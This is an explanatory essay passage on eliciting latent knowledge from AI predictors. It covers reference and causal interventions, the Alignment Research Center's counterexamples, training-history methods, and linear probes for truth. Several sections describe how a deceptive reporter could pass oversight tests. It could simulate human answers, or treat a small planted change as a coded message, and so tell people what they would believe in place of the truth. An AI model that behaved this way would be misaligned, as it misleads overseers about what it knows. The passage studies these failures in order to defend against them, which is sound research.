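Another reply to Putnam is that words have causal connections to things. Cats cause people to say "cat", and cherries usually don't. Button notes that causal connections can't fix the reference of words for things that have no causes or effects, as some philosophers believe of numbers, and that it is notoriously hard to define which causal connections count.

In a network, researchers can test causal connections by intervention. One of the prize-winning proposals, by Abram Demski, uses the reporter itself to define the intervention:

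1. Ask whether the diamond is in the room, and suppose the reporter answers "yes".
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes it answer "no".
3. Run the rest of the predictor's computation from the changed state.
4. Ask the reporter other questions, and have a person judge whether the new answers make sense together.

If the reporter is a direct translator, the change should remove the diamond from the predicted vault, and the later answers should follow from its absence. But the Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that would pass this test without translating. It monitors one small part of the predictor's state as a signal and simulates a human as usual unless that signal has been changed. It then treats the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and gives the answers a person would give under that supposition. Changing the signal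 is a smaller change than rearranging the whole vault, so the search for the smallest change finds the signal first, and the later answers all sound sensible.

The Othello experiments didn't have this loophole. The researchers scored the network's predicted moves, not further answers from the probe, and a probe with one fixed direction per square and state can't decode a message. But the researchers also knew which moves should become legal after each edit. If a thief uses a method that nobody understands, people can't say how the predicted video should change once the diamond is gone.

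### The history of a representation

A word's history may also help determine what it refers to. "Neptune" refers to a planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from them. The critic who raised the problem of easy truth suggests treating a network's representations the same way. Researchers would interpret the predictor early in training, while it is still simple, record when each representation appears, and follow it as the network grows. The reporter would learn from human experts' interpretations of the network's parts as well as from facts about the vault.

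Some entrants in the prize competition proposed a related method, which trains a reporter for each of a series of gradually more capable predictors. For the first predictor, direct translation may be the simplest way to answer questions. Each later reporter has to stay close to the one before it. If two successive predictors are similar enough, updating the translator should take a smaller change than replacing it with a simulator.

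The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of making predictions. For example, in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, a predictor could track every cell, or it could track gliders, patterns of cells that move across the grid as a unit. There may be no useful method halfway between the two. If the predictor begins to use the second method with a small weight, its predictions change only slightly, but the translator suddenly has to translate an entirely new representation. Adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier than learning to translate it. The result would be a reporter that translates some of the predictor's state and simulates people for the rest.

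This would be hard to detect with known facts, since both parts answer questions about them correctly. Still, a network's training history provides evidence that is missing from the finished network. For example, Pythia's training history showed that flexible alignment maps matched an algorithm before the model could do the task. The critic acknowledges that a network's concepts may change abruptly, and hopes that no single change would be complete enough to break the continuity of the record.

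### What the fixed form of a probe rules out

An ordinary probe leaves much less room for reinterpretation than the reporters in these arguments do. The rearrangement of the three-object world changed names and predicates together, but in an experiment with a probe, activations play the role of names, and the inputs determine them. Running a network on "Lagos" produces a particular activation, and the researcher can't treat the activation for "Lima" as the one for Lagos, so only the predicate can be reinterpreted. If "Gem" still refers to the diamond but "is a stone" now applies only to the camera, "Gem is a stone" becomes false. With the names fixed, known facts limit what a predicate can mean, at least for the objects tested.

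A linear probe also can't express most arbitrary dictionaries. By Cover's theorem, it can fit almost none of the possible yes-or-no labellings of a large enough set of facts. If a more flexible probe memorised such a labelling, it would fail on held-out facts. The shuffled city coordinates that Liétard and colleagues used as a control were in effect a rearrangement of this kind, and their probes predicted them much less accurately than the real ones. Some of the counterexamples from the vault also don't apply to a linear probe, because its output can't jump when the activation barely changes and it can't carry out a procedure that constructs a new dictionary for each question.

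However, giving the probe a fixed form doesn't rule out the human simulator. In the vault example, the simulator was complex because it had to model human reasoning. But a language model may already represent what people believe, because this helps it predict their writing. If it has a direction for "people would say this is true", a linear probe can read it as easily as a direction for truth. Both probes have the same number of weights, so limiting that number can't favour one over the other. The probes that followed Alice's stated opinion instead of a review's sentiment suggest that this can happen in practice.

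Held-out facts can separate a representation of the truth from one of what people believe only if the two differ on those facts and the researcher knows the truth. Common misconceptions meet both conditions, and so do the questions that Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly for "Bob". Linear probes succeeded on those questions, which is encouraging, but somebody knew the answers in all these tests. The tests can distinguish the truth from what Bob or the general public would say, but not from what the best-informed expert would say. That expert is like the observer who checks all 100 flaws in the camera.

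Some facts that nobody can check now will be checkable later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. In September 1846, Johann Galle saw it through a telescope about one degree from its calculated position. Researchers could record a probe's readings on open questions and compare them with the answers once those are known. If the readings turned out right where expert opinion had been wrong, they would support a truth direction in a way that no current set of labels can. But this method works only for questions that people eventually settle, so it would not cover a theft that leaves no trace.
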